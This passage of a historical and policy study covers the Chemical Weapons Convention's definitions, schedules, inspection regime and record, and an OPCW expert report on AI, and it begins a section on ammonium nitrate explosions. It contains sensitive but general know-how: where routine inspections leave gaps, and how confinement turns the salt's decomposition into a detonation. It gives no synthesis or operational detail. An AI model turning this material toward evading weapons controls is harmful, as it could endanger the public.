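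Article II then defines a chemical weapon. It starts with all toxic chemicals and their precursors, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and adds that the "types and quantities" must be consistent with those purposes. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. (It has nothing to do with general-purpose technology.)

The starting point is extremely broad. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. A precursor is any chemical that takes part at any stage in making one. These definitions cover much of what the chemical industry sells, so nearly everything depends on the exception. The permitted purposes are:

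- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful uses
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that do not depend on a chemical being poisonous
- law enforcement, including riot control

The convention therefore allows police to use tear gas but bans its use as a method of warfare. Disagreement over using tear gas in war had held up the Geneva Protocol in the US Senate.

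The condition about types and quantities gives inspectors something to measure. Suppose a textile works uses 20 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year. A stock of 10 tonnes fits that use, but 500 tonnes would last 25 years, and the owner would struggle to justify it whatever his stated intentions. West Germany's neighbours had relied on a similar quantity test in 1954. The Convention applies the test to every party.

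Because the definition depends on effect and purpose, it also covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet. When Gerhard Schrader made tabun in 1936, no list of war gases could have included it. Under the Convention, his first sample would have been legal as insecticide research, but the compound would have become illegal once the army wanted it as a weapon, with no need to amend the treaty.

Novichok nerve agents, one of which poisoned people in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, show the difference between the ban and the lists. Holding these agents as weapons had been illegal for parties since the treaty took effect. A change to the lists that took effect in June 2020 added several families of chemicals, including the Novichok agents, and made them subject to routine declarations and inspections.

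Even the simplified procedure for changing the lists takes up to 420 days when nobody objects: 60 for the OPCW's director-general to evaluate the proposal, 90 for its Executive Council to consider it, 90 for governments to object, and 180 before the change takes effect. If the convention banned only listed chemicals, a new agent would stay legal for most of that time, and probably for much longer, because a government that discovered one in secret would be unlikely to propose listing it.

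The criterion is hard to apply because nobody can see a purpose, a problem that Theodore Burton's proposed export ban also faced in 1925. The Convention's negotiators therefore added lists of chemicals to give companies and inspectors a starting point.

### The Schedules

The three Schedules set how closely governments must monitor particular chemicals, but the treaty states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". UK government guidance (2016) describes the ranking as roughly based on a chemical's commercial use and its relevance to chemical warfare.

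Schedule 1 contains known warfare agents, close chemical relatives and some final-stage precursors, all of which have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry may make on a large scale, including some that armies have used as weapons. Many entries cover a whole family of related compounds, so a chemist cannot avoid the list by slightly changing a molecule.

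The treaty also covers plants that make organic chemicals outside the Schedules. According to the UK guidance, these plants are relevant because they are versatile. They resemble the Leverkusen works that worried Victor Lefebure. The rules are stricter for compounds containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, because nerve agents and mustard gas contain one or more of these elements.

| Category | Examples | A site must be declared above | Inspectors may visit above |
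|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | 100 g a year for research or medicine; any amount made for protection | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2A, specially marked | BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg a year | 10 kg a year |
| Schedule 2A, others | Amiton, PFIB | 100 kg a year | 1 tonne a year |
| Schedule 2B | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes a year |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |
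| Unlisted organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Many pesticides | 30 tonnes a year at one plant | 200 tonnes a year at one plant |
| Other unlisted organic chemicals | Urea, methanol | 200 tonnes a year at the site | 200 tonnes a year at the site |

For Schedule 2, the amounts cover chemicals that a plant makes, processes or consumes. In the rows below it, only production counts.

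The table leaves out some of the industry this history began with. Governments do not have to declare sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons as producers of unlisted chemicals. An ammonia plant is also outside every category, because ammonia contains no carbon and is not on a Schedule. But a government must declare a plant that turns ammonia into urea, a common fertilizer, if the plant makes more than 200 tonnes of urea a year.

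The convention also limits how many inspections a country must accept each year at its Schedule 3 and unlisted-chemical sites. The combined maximum is three plus 5 per cent of the number of declared sites, up to a limit of 20. A country with 100 such sites could receive eight inspections a year. A country with 340 would reach the limit, and one with 1,000 could receive only enough inspections to visit each site once in fifty years.

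### Four chemicals under the rules

Sarin is in Schedule 1. A government may have it only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, such as testing gas masks. It may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and acquire no more than one tonne in a year. One tonne is less than a ten-thousandth of the tabun made at Dyhernfurth. Most production must take place in a single small facility with no reaction vessel larger than 100 litres. The government must describe a new facility to the OPCW at least 180 days before the facility starts operating, then report every year what it made and why. Inspectors visit and may install monitoring instruments. A research laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year does not have to declare anything. A government may transfer sarin only to another party to the convention, with 30 days' notice, and the recipient may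 not pass it on to a third country.

Thiodiglycol, the mustard gas precursor that Iraq bought in 1983, is in Schedule 2. The convention sets no fixed ceiling on civilian production, since makers of inks and textiles need the chemical. FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* warned American firms that the rules could apply even to makers of ballpoint pens. Any site that makes, processes or consumes more than a tonne a year must report the quantities and purposes. Above 10 tonnes, inspectors may come with 48 hours' notice and stay for up to 96 hours. They look at records and check that nobody has diverted the chemical to weapons.

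The Belgian plant that supplied Iraq's 500 tons would have far exceeded both thresholds. Belgium would also have had to report its total exports by destination, so the OPCW could have compared them with the importing country's figures. Since April 2000, parties to the treaty may trade Schedule 2 chemicals only with one another. Iraq did not join until 2009, so a sale to Iraq between those dates would have been illegal even if the chemical was meant for making ink.

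Phosgene is in Schedule 3 because manufacturers use it on a large scale, now mainly for plastics. A site that makes more than 30 tonnes a year must declare it. If the site makes more than 200 tonnes, inspectors may visit with 120 hours' notice, normally for no more than 24 hours. These checks are much looser than those for thiodiglycol. A company reports its phosgene output only as a range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, so a plant could divert several thousand tonnes without moving into another range. Governments report exact national totals, but they rely on their companies' figures. Inspectors check in particular that the site is not making Schedule 1 chemicals, and they may see records only if the host government agrees that this would help.

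The phosgene tank that burst in Hamburg in 1928 would have raised a clearer legal question under the Chemical Weapons Convention than it did under Versailles. Stoltzenberg would have needed a peaceful purpose for the phosgene, and the amount in the tank would have had to be consistent with that purpose. But routine inspections would not have checked this unless the firm produced phosgene above the treaty's thresholds.

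Chlorine is in none of the Schedules, and making it does not bring a plant into the unlisted category either, because it is not an organic chemical. A company can make any amount for water treatment or plastics without declaring it. But chlorine still meets the treaty's definition of a toxic chemical. Under the treaty, the 5,730 cylinders that German troops buried near Ypres would have been illegal weapons as soon as the army set them aside for the attack, weeks before it released the gas.

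Chlorine could have gone into Schedule 3 under the treaty's guidelines, since armies have used it as a weapon and industry makes it in large quantities. The negotiators presumably left it out because so many plants make it that declarations would reveal little. Chlorine is under the same ban as sarin, but almost nobody routinely checks what happens to it. The OPCW can still investigate an alleged attack, or inspect a suspected site at another party's request.

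### Protecting trade and company secrets

Article VI gives every party the right to make, trade and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes. It also requires the OPCW to avoid "undue intrusion" into civilian work. In Article XI, the parties promise to allow "the fullest possible exchange" of chemicals, equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and not to restrict trade with each other in ways that conflict with their treaty obligations. These promises gave countries that wanted to build a chemical industry a reason to join.

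Companies were more worried about what inspectors might learn. An annex on confidentiality requires the OPCW to ask for only the information it needs and to keep irrelevant facts out of its reports. Its staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. If a company's secret leaks anyway, the OPCW can discipline the employee responsible, who in serious cases may also lose immunity from prosecution, but the organization itself is not liable for the breach.

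When one party suspects another of cheating, it can ask for a challenge inspection at any site, declared or not. The inspected country learns the location at least 12 hours before the team arrives at its border and must give access within the requested area no later than 108 hours after that arrival. In the meantime, inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site, though not search people or private cars. Under rules called managed access, the host may limit what inspectors see inside. It may remove papers, cover equipment, switch off computers or let inspectors choose a sample of buildings at random, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it hides is unrelated to weapons.

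Managed access gives an honest firm a better option than BASF had when Allied visitors came to Oppau in 1919, because the firm can cover its catalyst and still let inspectors test a pipe for nerve agent. A government with something to hide can use the same rules to delay, but it has to offer some other explanation for what it conceals.

Protecting secrets also weakens the treaty's coverage of new weapons. Under managed access, the host may limit a chemical test to detecting listed chemicals or the substances they break down into. Routine sampling is also used to check for undeclared listed chemicals. A new poison would be illegal under the general purpose criterion, but a test limited to listed chemicals and their breakdown products would not identify it. Inspectors would need other evidence, such as weapons, suspicious documents or equipment that did not fit the plant's stated business.

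### How industry came to support the treaty

In the 1920s, American chemical manufacturers helped defeat the Geneva Protocol in the Senate. By the late 1980s, they and their counterparts abroad were helping to design a much more intrusive treaty. Governments had begun to test inspections at working factories. A catalogue by CBW Events lists Australia's June 1986 paper to the Geneva negotiations on a trial inspection in the chemical industry. Hawke (1989), then Australia's prime minister, told chemical executives in *Speech at Opening Dinner Government/Industry Conference Against Chemical Weapons* that such trials had helped both sides understand the remaining technical problems.

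He was opening a conference in Canberra that brought together company representatives and officials from between 65 and 70 governments. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* reports that industry representatives speaking for 95 per cent of the world's chemical producers pledged to support a treaty. American, European, Japanese and Australian industry groups had spent months negotiating the statement. Confidentiality had been one of the main disputes about inspections. The last difficulty was persuading developing countries, which feared that a ban would slow their economic growth. Iran and Iraq were among those that accepted the pledge, while Libya and Syria stayed away.

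The companies had several reasons to cooperate. Some of their products had helped Iraq to make gas. Early in 1989 a crisis broke out over a chemical weapons plant at Rabta in Libya, in which the West German firm Imhausen was involved. Vrije Universiteit Brussel and GRIP's *Chemical Weapons Proliferation* (1991), the proceedings of a Brussels conference, treated the affair as evidence that export controls were needed until there was a treaty. Hawke told the executives that without a treaty they would face more suspicion, and honest traders would face more discrimination. Common rules would let a company show that its business was legitimate. They would also be easier to follow than different restrictions in every country, though companies could expect to face both common rules and national restrictions for some time.

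Trade was another motive, particularly in the United States, where the Senate had to approve the treaty. In a letter quoted in FAS's *Business backs the CWC*, Fred Webber, the president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, warned that the country could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in foreign sales if it stayed out. The treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members made this warning credible. But the industry exported $60 billion of goods, so even a $1 billion loss would have been less than 2 per cent of its exports. Avoiding another scandal may have mattered to the industry as much as protecting sales.

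The association's members owned more than 90 per cent of American capacity for basic chemicals, according to FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. A group representing mostly small makers of organic chemicals also supported the treaty, as did drug and biotechnology associations. Industry representatives had followed the negotiations closely. They did so to make sure the treaty would not harm American business, according to a 1996 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, *Ratify the Chemical Weapons Treaty as a Force Against Terrorism*. Their involvement probably made the inspections more workable, but also gave them a chance to seek high thresholds and strong protection for secrets.

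Opponents doubted that the associations spoke for all the affected companies. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) claimed that as many as 8,000 American companies might have to file reports, and that most of them knew little about the treaty. Supporters put the number of companies at about 2,000. The critics also argued that government trial inspections had shown how easily a company could lose confidential information. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* predicted heavy costs for chemical companies and inspections of farm businesses that used certain fertilizers or pesticides.

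The high thresholds weaken this objection, because most small users never reach them. A company above the thresholds would still have to pay staff to keep records and receive inspectors, which a large firm could afford more easily than a small one. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect.

Industry support has also had limits since then. The International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA) objected when the OPCW began work on chemical safety and security, partly because that work could suggest that the industry was fundamentally unsafe. The council wanted the OPCW to explain how the work followed from the treaty.

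### The Australia Group

Governments that had discovered their companies' sales to Iraq acted before the Convention was agreed. In 1985 Australia invited 14 other countries and the European Commission to a meeting in Brussels, where they agreed to coordinate their national export controls. They became known as the Australia Group. Members share information and a common list of controlled chemicals and equipment, to which they later added biological materials. Each government decides on export licences under its own laws, but the others expect it to refuse a sale if it suspects that the buyer is making weapons.

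The Australia Group has no treaty or inspectors. It grew from 19 members in early 1989 to 42 countries and the European Union by 2023, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023). The group's *Export Control List* (2025) begins with thiodiglycol and also includes chemicals outside the Convention's Schedules, such as potassium fluoride, an ordinary industrial salt.

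Members at first described their cooperation as temporary. In January 1989 a British minister told Parliament that members were coordinating controls "pending" a worldwide ban, as Hansard's *Chemical Weapons Control* records. In August 1992 Australia promised on the group's behalf that members would review the controls, aiming to remove them for countries that fully complied with the new treaty, but the group continued and grew.

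Iran, Cuba and other developing countries have complained that this contradicts Article XI. They accepted the ban and the inspections, and expected free trade in civilian chemicals in return. A group of mostly rich suppliers can still require licences for sales to them, even for chemicals not on the Schedules, and the buyers have no vote on the group's list. Nayan (2008), an Indian analyst, argued that a dominant bloc of members, or even one power, sometimes shaped the group's work to fit its own view of the threat. In 1925 the Turkish delegate had raised much the same objection to a ban on exporting gas.

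The Australia Group replies that its controls do not hinder legitimate trade and that they make suppliers more willing to sell by giving them more confidence in the buyer. Its members can also cite Article XI of the treaty, which rules out restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken". One of those obligations, in Article I, is never to help anyone make chemical weapons, so a government with good evidence against a buyer must be able to stop the sale, even if the buyer's country has joined the Convention.

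That is a strong defence of individual refusals, but a weaker one of requiring licences for every sale of a listed chemical to some parties but not others, since most of those buyers are under no suspicion. Its strength there depends largely on how often governments refuse licences and how long honest buyers have to wait. India had long been subject to such controls. WorldECR's *India joins the Australia Group* (2018) reports that it joined the group in January 2018. Membership gave India a say in what other countries could buy.

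## What inspections of the chemical industry have caught and missed

Since 1997 the Chemical Weapons Convention has given inspectors regular access to civilian chemical plants, which the Allied inspectors of the 1920s never had. Inspectors from the OPCW, which administers the treaty, have confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that governments declared, but their routine visits to industry have done little to uncover the chemical attacks of the same period.

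### A routine visit

Most inspections are routine and are not prompted by suspicion. The OPCW randomly selects Schedule 3 sites and plants that make unlisted chemicals, then notifies the country's government, which alerts the company. National law must require the company to cooperate. The British Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2024 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* explains that companies, universities and individuals working with certain toxic chemicals must provide information and access.

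The inspectors enter the country at an agreed point, where officials may examine their equipment. At the plant, staff brief them for up to three hours on the site, its products and its safety rules. The inspectors then walk through the plant and compare what they see with the government's declaration. They seldom take samples for analysis, and did so in six of 200 inspections in 2024 (OPCW, 2025).

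Within 24 hours of finishing an inspection, the team discusses its preliminary findings with officials and plant managers, and both sides sign the findings. The inspectors have ten days to write a confidential final report, and the government may add comments. If the report contains an "uncertainty", a doubt about compliance that the team could not settle, the OPCW's director-general asks the government to explain. An unsatisfactory answer goes to the Executive Council, which represents 41 member governments.

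The inspections are short. In 2024, inspecting a plant that made unlisted chemicals took about eight inspector-days on average, the equivalent of four people working for two days. Inspecting a Schedule 2 site took about 18 inspector-days.

### How often inspectors come

The table combines the number of sites at the end of 2024 with the number of inspections in 2025, which comes from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The last column is the number of sites open to inspection divided by the number of inspections in 2025.

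| Type of site | Declared | Open to inspection | Inspections in 2025 | Average years between visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 49 | 5 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 37 |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 4,617 | 4,441 | 130 | 34 |
| Total | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 25 |

An average plant in the largest group has a little over a one-in-four chance of being inspected in any ten-year period. That may be enough to worry a company that plans to make weapons for decades, but a shorter project would probably escape inspection.

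Before the pandemic, the OPCW made 241 industry inspections a year. It planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but warned in March 2026 that rising costs and poor security might prevent it from completing the 2026 plan. Its regular budget has been roughly €80 million a year, which also pays for work on old weapons, training and investigations. India's *Agenda Item 13* (2025), a statement on the 2026–2027 budget, praised the OPCW for proposing no nominal increase but urged it to return to 241 inspections. Without an increase, inflation reduces what the budget can buy. Late payments by member governments forced the OPCW to take €3 million from its reserves in 2025. TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* reported that members would consider changes to the 2027 programme and budget in November 2026.

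### Stockpiles and paperwork

The OPCW's largest achievement was the destruction of declared stockpiles. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons, bringing the world total destroyed to 70,494 tonnes of the most dangerous class of declared agents. The total includes about three tonnes that governments withdrew for permitted uses, and is roughly six times the amount of tabun IG Farben made at Dyhernfurth. Fourteen countries also declared 97 former chemical weapons plants. They destroyed 74 and converted 23 to permitted purposes.

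This work was expensive and dangerous, but the inspectors knew where the weapons were because the owners had told them. Weapons left over from earlier wars are still a large problem. By the end of January 2026, Japan had destroyed about 86 per cent of the 174,417 declared chemical weapons that its forces had abandoned in China.

Industry inspections have found much less. In 2024 they produced no uncertainties, though eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention. In 108, the inspectors recommended that the government add information to its declaration. Three teams arrived at plants that were on the list only because of a mistake in the declaration.

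Trade reports contain many more errors. Governments reported 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the declaration threshold in 2023, and in 567 of them (70 per cent) the importing and exporting countries' figures did not agree. The figures can differ because a shipment leaves in December and arrives in January, or because two customs offices classify a mixture differently. But the errors make it harder to notice a real diversion. In 1983 the Dutch company KBS bought 500 tons of thiodiglycol for Iraq. That is about 5 per cent of the roughly 9,300 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals that countries traded in 2023. A diversion of that size would stand out in accurate records but is easier to overlook in these.

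The treaty allows governments to request a challenge inspection of a suspected secret site. As far as the public record shows, none has ever done so. The OPCW recorded no request in 2024, and Director-General Fernando Arias mentioned none when he reviewed the organisation's work in March 2026. A government that requests an inspection may have to reveal its intelligence, and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. After almost thirty years without a request, the first would also be a very serious accusation.

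### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people by an American estimate. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation removed and destroyed. President Bashar al-Assad's government amended the declaration 20 times under pressure from OPCW specialists, adding a production plant, four research sites and six warfare agents that it had initially left out.

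Sampling caught at least one discrepancy. In November 2018 inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at a military research centre in Barzah, Syria, where a special decision gave them access to every room. Six years later the Syrian government had still not explained why the chemical was there, and the inspectors could not force it to.

Meanwhile, Syrian forces continued to use chemical weapons. By January 2026 an OPCW team had identified those responsible for seven attacks. It attributed sarin and chlorine attacks to the government's forces and a 2015 mustard gas attack on the town of Marea to Islamic State. In the most recent case, it found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a pressurized cylinder on caves at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people. Earlier investigators had identified the object as an industrial chlorine cylinder. Routine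 inspections could not have detected this diversion because chlorine is not on the Schedules.

Inspectors learned much more after Assad fled in December 2024. Syria had originally listed 26 locations, according to the Associated Press (2026), but the OPCW now thinks more than 100 may have been involved. In May 2026 its teams found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* reports that Syria's representative spoke of more than 70, along with raw ingredients for sarin. The following month the new government declared another production plant and two storage sites.

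In August 2026 the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, all unfilled. It had not confirmed the destruction of any chemical munitions from Syria since 2014. Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons* reports that OPCW members had restored Syria's voting rights in July, after suspending them in 2021.

Inspectors still face problems in Syria even with a cooperative government. In January 2026 they went to a base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders and learned that someone had removed them a month earlier. Syrian officials said a scrapyard had destroyed them. Nineteen of the 26 issues the OPCW has raised about Syria's declaration since 2014 remain open. In November 2026 the Syrian state news agency SANA reported in *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تشيد بتعاون سوريا في تدمير أسلحة* that a team had just found more equipment probably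 connected with the weapons programme.

### Novichok and epibatidine

In September 2017 the OPCW announced that Russia had destroyed its whole declared chemical weapons stockpile. Less than six months later, a Novichok nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury. They survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after coming into contact with the same agent. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but did not identify who had made it. Britain blames Russia, which denies responsibility.

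Even perfect inspections of the chemical industry would probably have missed the nerve agent used to poison the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020. A few milligrams of a nerve agent can kill, so a small government laboratory could make enough for an assassination. The OPCW found that the agent closely resembled the Novichok agents added to Schedule 1 that June, but the exact compound was not on the list.

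Navalny survived that attack and died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a poison from South American frogs. Chemists began synthesizing it in the 1990s as a possible painkiller, but abandoned the work because the drug was too dangerous. The OPCW has not confirmed the five governments' finding. Arias replied that any toxic chemical becomes a chemical weapon when someone uses it to kill, whether it comes from a frog or a laboratory. The general purpose criterion therefore covers epibatidine, but inspectors do not look for it on routine inspections.

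### Tear gas in Ukraine

Ukraine says a Russian drone dropped a grenade containing CS on its troops near Illinka, in the Dnipropetrovsk region, on 20 September 2024. CS is a tear gas that the treaty bans in warfare. Ukraine gave the OPCW a grenade shell and two soil samples from a trench, and two laboratories independently found CS. OPCW experts also checked the digital files and confirmed that Ukraine had properly recorded who handled the evidence.

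The OPCW did not say who had dropped the grenade, so Chemistry World's headline, *OPCW confirms Russia likely used riot control agent CS gas in Ukraine*, went further than the OPCW had. Syria is the only country for which member governments have asked the organization to set up a system for identifying attackers. It can still give technical help to a country that investigates an attack on its own territory.

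Ukraine used that help in its own investigation and reported results to the treaty's other members in November 2026, while the investigation was still under way. Quell (2026) writes in *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* that the investigation connected the weapons to the Russian military for the first time. The evidence included a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel. According to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*, investigators traced the grenade to a Russian state arms enterprise that supplied it through a military arsenal, which would mean it was not diverted from a civilian plant.

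Britain's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero) says OPCW staff confirmed that the investigation's methods met their standards. This confirmation makes the report more credible, but it is not an OPCW finding against Russia. Reuters' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* reports that 34 countries and the EU called on the OPCW to identify those responsible.

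Ukraine says Russia has used chemical munitions more than 14,000 times since 2022, and that 3,000 of these uses required medical care. The OPCW has confirmed the tear gas CS in samples from several incidents but has not verified Ukraine's totals. Russia rejects the accusations. In TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*, Russia's representative accuses Ukraine of using tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent that farmers also use to fumigate soil. In 2024, the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, but the OPCW's published findings from Ukraine confirm only CS.

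### What Aum Shinrikyo could buy

Aum Shinrikyo was a wealthy Japanese religious cult whose members included young scientists. In June 1994 it released sarin in Matsumoto, killing eight people, one of whom died years later. On 20 March 1995 members released the gas on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands.

The cult bought much of its equipment and raw material through companies it controlled, mostly in ordinary commercial transactions. Its chemists could make sarin in a laboratory, but the plant they built near Mount Fuji to produce about 70 tonnes leaked and never worked properly. Early in 1995 the cult destroyed most of its sarin after a newspaper reported that police had found chemical traces near its compound. It made the sarin used in Tokyo in a hurry, and it was only about one-third pure. A purer agent and a better way of spreading it could have killed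 far more people.

Even if the Convention had been in force, its routine inspections would probably not have stopped the cult. One of the main raw materials is a Schedule 3 chemical, and producers of these chemicals declare how much they make but not who buys it. The plant would have been illegal, so the cult would not have declared it, and routine inspections cover only declared sites. An inspector who got inside would have seen at once that something was wrong.

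The cult's neighbours complained of strange smells, and in 1993 Australian customs officers fined two of its members for bringing in mislabelled chemicals. Police, customs officers and suspicious suppliers are better placed to catch such a group than an inspectorate in The Hague. The Convention can help by requiring governments to pass criminal laws and control what happens on their own territory. Japan later declared the cult's plant to the OPCW, so it is one of the 97 former weapons plants.

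### The OPCW and AI

Aum's difficulties show that buying chemicals is easier than learning to make a weapon from them. The OPCW has begun to ask whether AI could change this. It held a conference on AI with Morocco in October 2024, and a working group of outside experts started on 1 January 2025 (OPCW, 2025).

The group's report, *Artificial Intelligence* (OPCW, 2026), finds that AI already helps chemists plan syntheses and predict how toxic a compound will be. The same tools could reduce the time and expertise needed to design a poison. The group was particularly interested in automated laboratories, some of which customers can use over the internet. These laboratories could reduce the need for skilled chemists and make suspicious work harder to recognize. They are still used mainly in advanced research, but the group expects them to spread and wants the OPCW to monitor them and develop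 warning signs of misuse.

Aum's chemists could already make nerve agents in the laboratory, so help with running a plant would probably have been more useful to them than a new molecule or automated laboratory equipment. A group that wanted only enough poison for a few murders might gain more from the laboratory tools.

The experts also recommended that the OPCW use AI in its own work. Software could extract data from declarations and flag inconsistencies for staff to check, which might help with the hundreds of mismatched transfers. The organization first has to finish replacing its declaration system, which was about 40 per cent complete at the end of 2024. The software's results would also depend on what governments chose to declare. Satellite images and other public information might provide an independent check on the declarations, although the group recommended them mainly for preparing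 inspections.

### Where the violations came from

The known cases differ in who carried them out and in how much they depended on civilian industry.

| Case | Who was responsible | Part played by civilian industry |
|---|---|---|
| Sarin in Syria | Assad's government | Supplied some materials |
| Chlorine in Syria | Assad's government | Made the chlorine |
| Mustard gas at Marea | Islamic State | Unclear |
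| Novichok in Salisbury | Russia, according to Britain | None known |
| CS in Ukraine | Russia, according to Ukraine | None known |
| Sarin in Japan | Aum Shinrikyo | Supplied materials and equipment |

State programmes account for most of these cases and, because of Eastern Ghouta, most of the deaths. Small groups also made weapons, but Aum needed money and trained chemists, and Islamic State controlled territory. Civilian companies appear mainly as suppliers, and some may not have known what their customers intended. In 2019 a Belgian court convicted three companies of exporting chemicals to Syria and Lebanon without the required licences. The chemicals included isopropanol, a common solvent that can also be used to make sarin. Nobody has shown publicly that this isopropanol was used in weapons.

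No public case since 1997 involves a declared civilian plant that secretly made chemical weapons. Inspections may have deterred companies and governments from trying, or there may have been little reason to try, since a government that wants nerve agents can build a special plant, as Germany did at Dyhernfurth. The record is also biased towards weapons that someone used. A government that diverted chemicals and stored the product would leave no victims and might never attract attention.

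The inspection results cannot rule this out. In 2024 inspectors visited 137 of the 4,441 plants making unlisted chemicals and recorded no uncertainties. Suppose they chose the plants at random and would have recognized every violation. If a share *p* of all the plants were cheating, the chance that every plant they visited was honest would be:

(1 − *p*)¹³⁷

This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 2.2 per cent, or about 96 plants. One clean year is therefore compatible with dozens of violators, and with more if inspectors sometimes miss violations. Several clean years in a row would lower that number, but only for declared plants, which would not include one like Aum's.

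## Ammonium nitrate: a fertilizer that can still explode

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers poisons but not explosives, so it does not cover ammonium nitrate, the salt of ammonia and nitric acid. Governments control the salt through national safety and police laws. They have not tried to abolish it, because farms and mines use it in enormous quantities. Russia makes a quarter of the world's supply. *Russia Stops Ammonium Nitrate Exports for 1 Month* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reports that the Russian government stopped most exports for a month in March 2026 to keep enough for spring planting. Britain still makes ammonium nitrate at Brunner Mond's old site in Billingham, though *Warning over UK Nitram production at CF Fertilisers* (Case, 2026) reports that the current owner was temporarily suspending production.

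### Why a stable salt can detonate

Ammonium nitrate is hard to set off by accident. It does not burn on its own, and farm workers routinely shovel and spread it. But each crystal contains both ammonium, which can react with oxygen, and nitrate, which supplies oxygen. At ordinary temperatures the two react so slowly that the salt can be stored for years. Strong heating speeds up the reaction, which gives off gas and more heat.

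If the gas and heat can escape, the salt may melt and decompose without exploding. If they are confined, pressure and temperature rise, and the decomposition can turn into a detonation, in which a shock wave sets off each layer of the material as it passes. In a large heap, the outer material can trap gas and heat inside. Contaminants add to the danger because some burn in the oxygen from the nitrate and others speed up its decomposition. A strong shock from another explosion can also detonate the salt without any fire.

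### Oppau, 21 September 1921

Around the end of the First World War, BASF's Oppau works began making ammonium sulphate nitrate, a fertilizer that combines ammonium sulphate and ammonium nitrate. Farmers bought it seasonally, so the company stored it in large silos, where it set as hard as rock. Workers loosened it by drilling holes and firing small explosive charges in them. They had done this more than 20,000 times without problems, according to BASF's *100th anniversary of the Oppau explosion*. Ammonium sulphate is harmless, and tests in 1919 had suggested that the mixture could not explode.

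At 7:32 a.m., one of these blasts set off part of the 4,500 tonnes in silo 110. Seismographs recorded two explosions half a second apart, the first weak and the second devastating. The French Ministry of Environment's *Explosion in a nitrogenous fertiliser plant* (2008) gives the official toll as 561 dead, 1,952 injured and 7,500 homeless. Some of the victims were on three trains bringing workers in for the next shift. The explosion destroyed more than a thousand buildings and broke windows as far as Frankfurt, over 80 kilometres from the plant. Experts estimated that only about a tenth of the fertilizer had exploded.

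Carl Bosch told the mourners that nobody had been negligent and that the cause lay in physical conditions science could not yet explain. The plant was making ammonia again within eleven weeks. A committee of the German parliament later accepted that managers, chemists and supervisors had acted in good faith, and concluded that nobody could reliably determine the cause.

The investigators identified a change in production as a likely contributor. Early in 1921, BASF had stopped cooling the hot liquid in a screw machine and started spraying it into the silo, which changed the salt's texture and moisture. The French Ministry of Environment points out that nobody repeated the explosion tests on the new product. Some parts of the heap were probably also richer in ammonium nitrate than others. FFI's *A factual clarification and chemical-technical reassessment of the 1921 Oppau explosion disaster*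 (2016), a Norwegian defence research study, is less critical of BASF. It calls the spray-dried fertilizer an unforeseen disaster in waiting and argues that the science of the time was inadequate to explain it.

BASF did have one recent warning. Two months earlier, 19 people had died at Kriewald, then in Germany, when someone detonated an explosive in a railway wagon of ammonium nitrate.

The 20,000 safe blasts were also weaker evidence than they seemed. If each blast had a one-in-6,700 chance of setting off the heap, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of 20,000 blasts without a disaster. The workers had fired about 7,000 charges a year over less than three years, so their record was compatible with a risk of roughly one disaster a year, even if the fertilizer had never changed. Most of the blasts were probably in the older product, which made the record even less relevant to the newer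 one.

### Five accidents

| Accident | Amount of fertilizer | Deaths | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppau, September 1921 | 4,500 tonnes, of which about 450 exploded | 561 | Blasting to loosen the heap |
| Texas City, April 1947 | About 2,300 tons on the first ship | About 580 | Fire in the ship's hold |
| Toulouse, September 2001 | About 300 tonnes | 31 | Probably contamination with an incompatible chemical |
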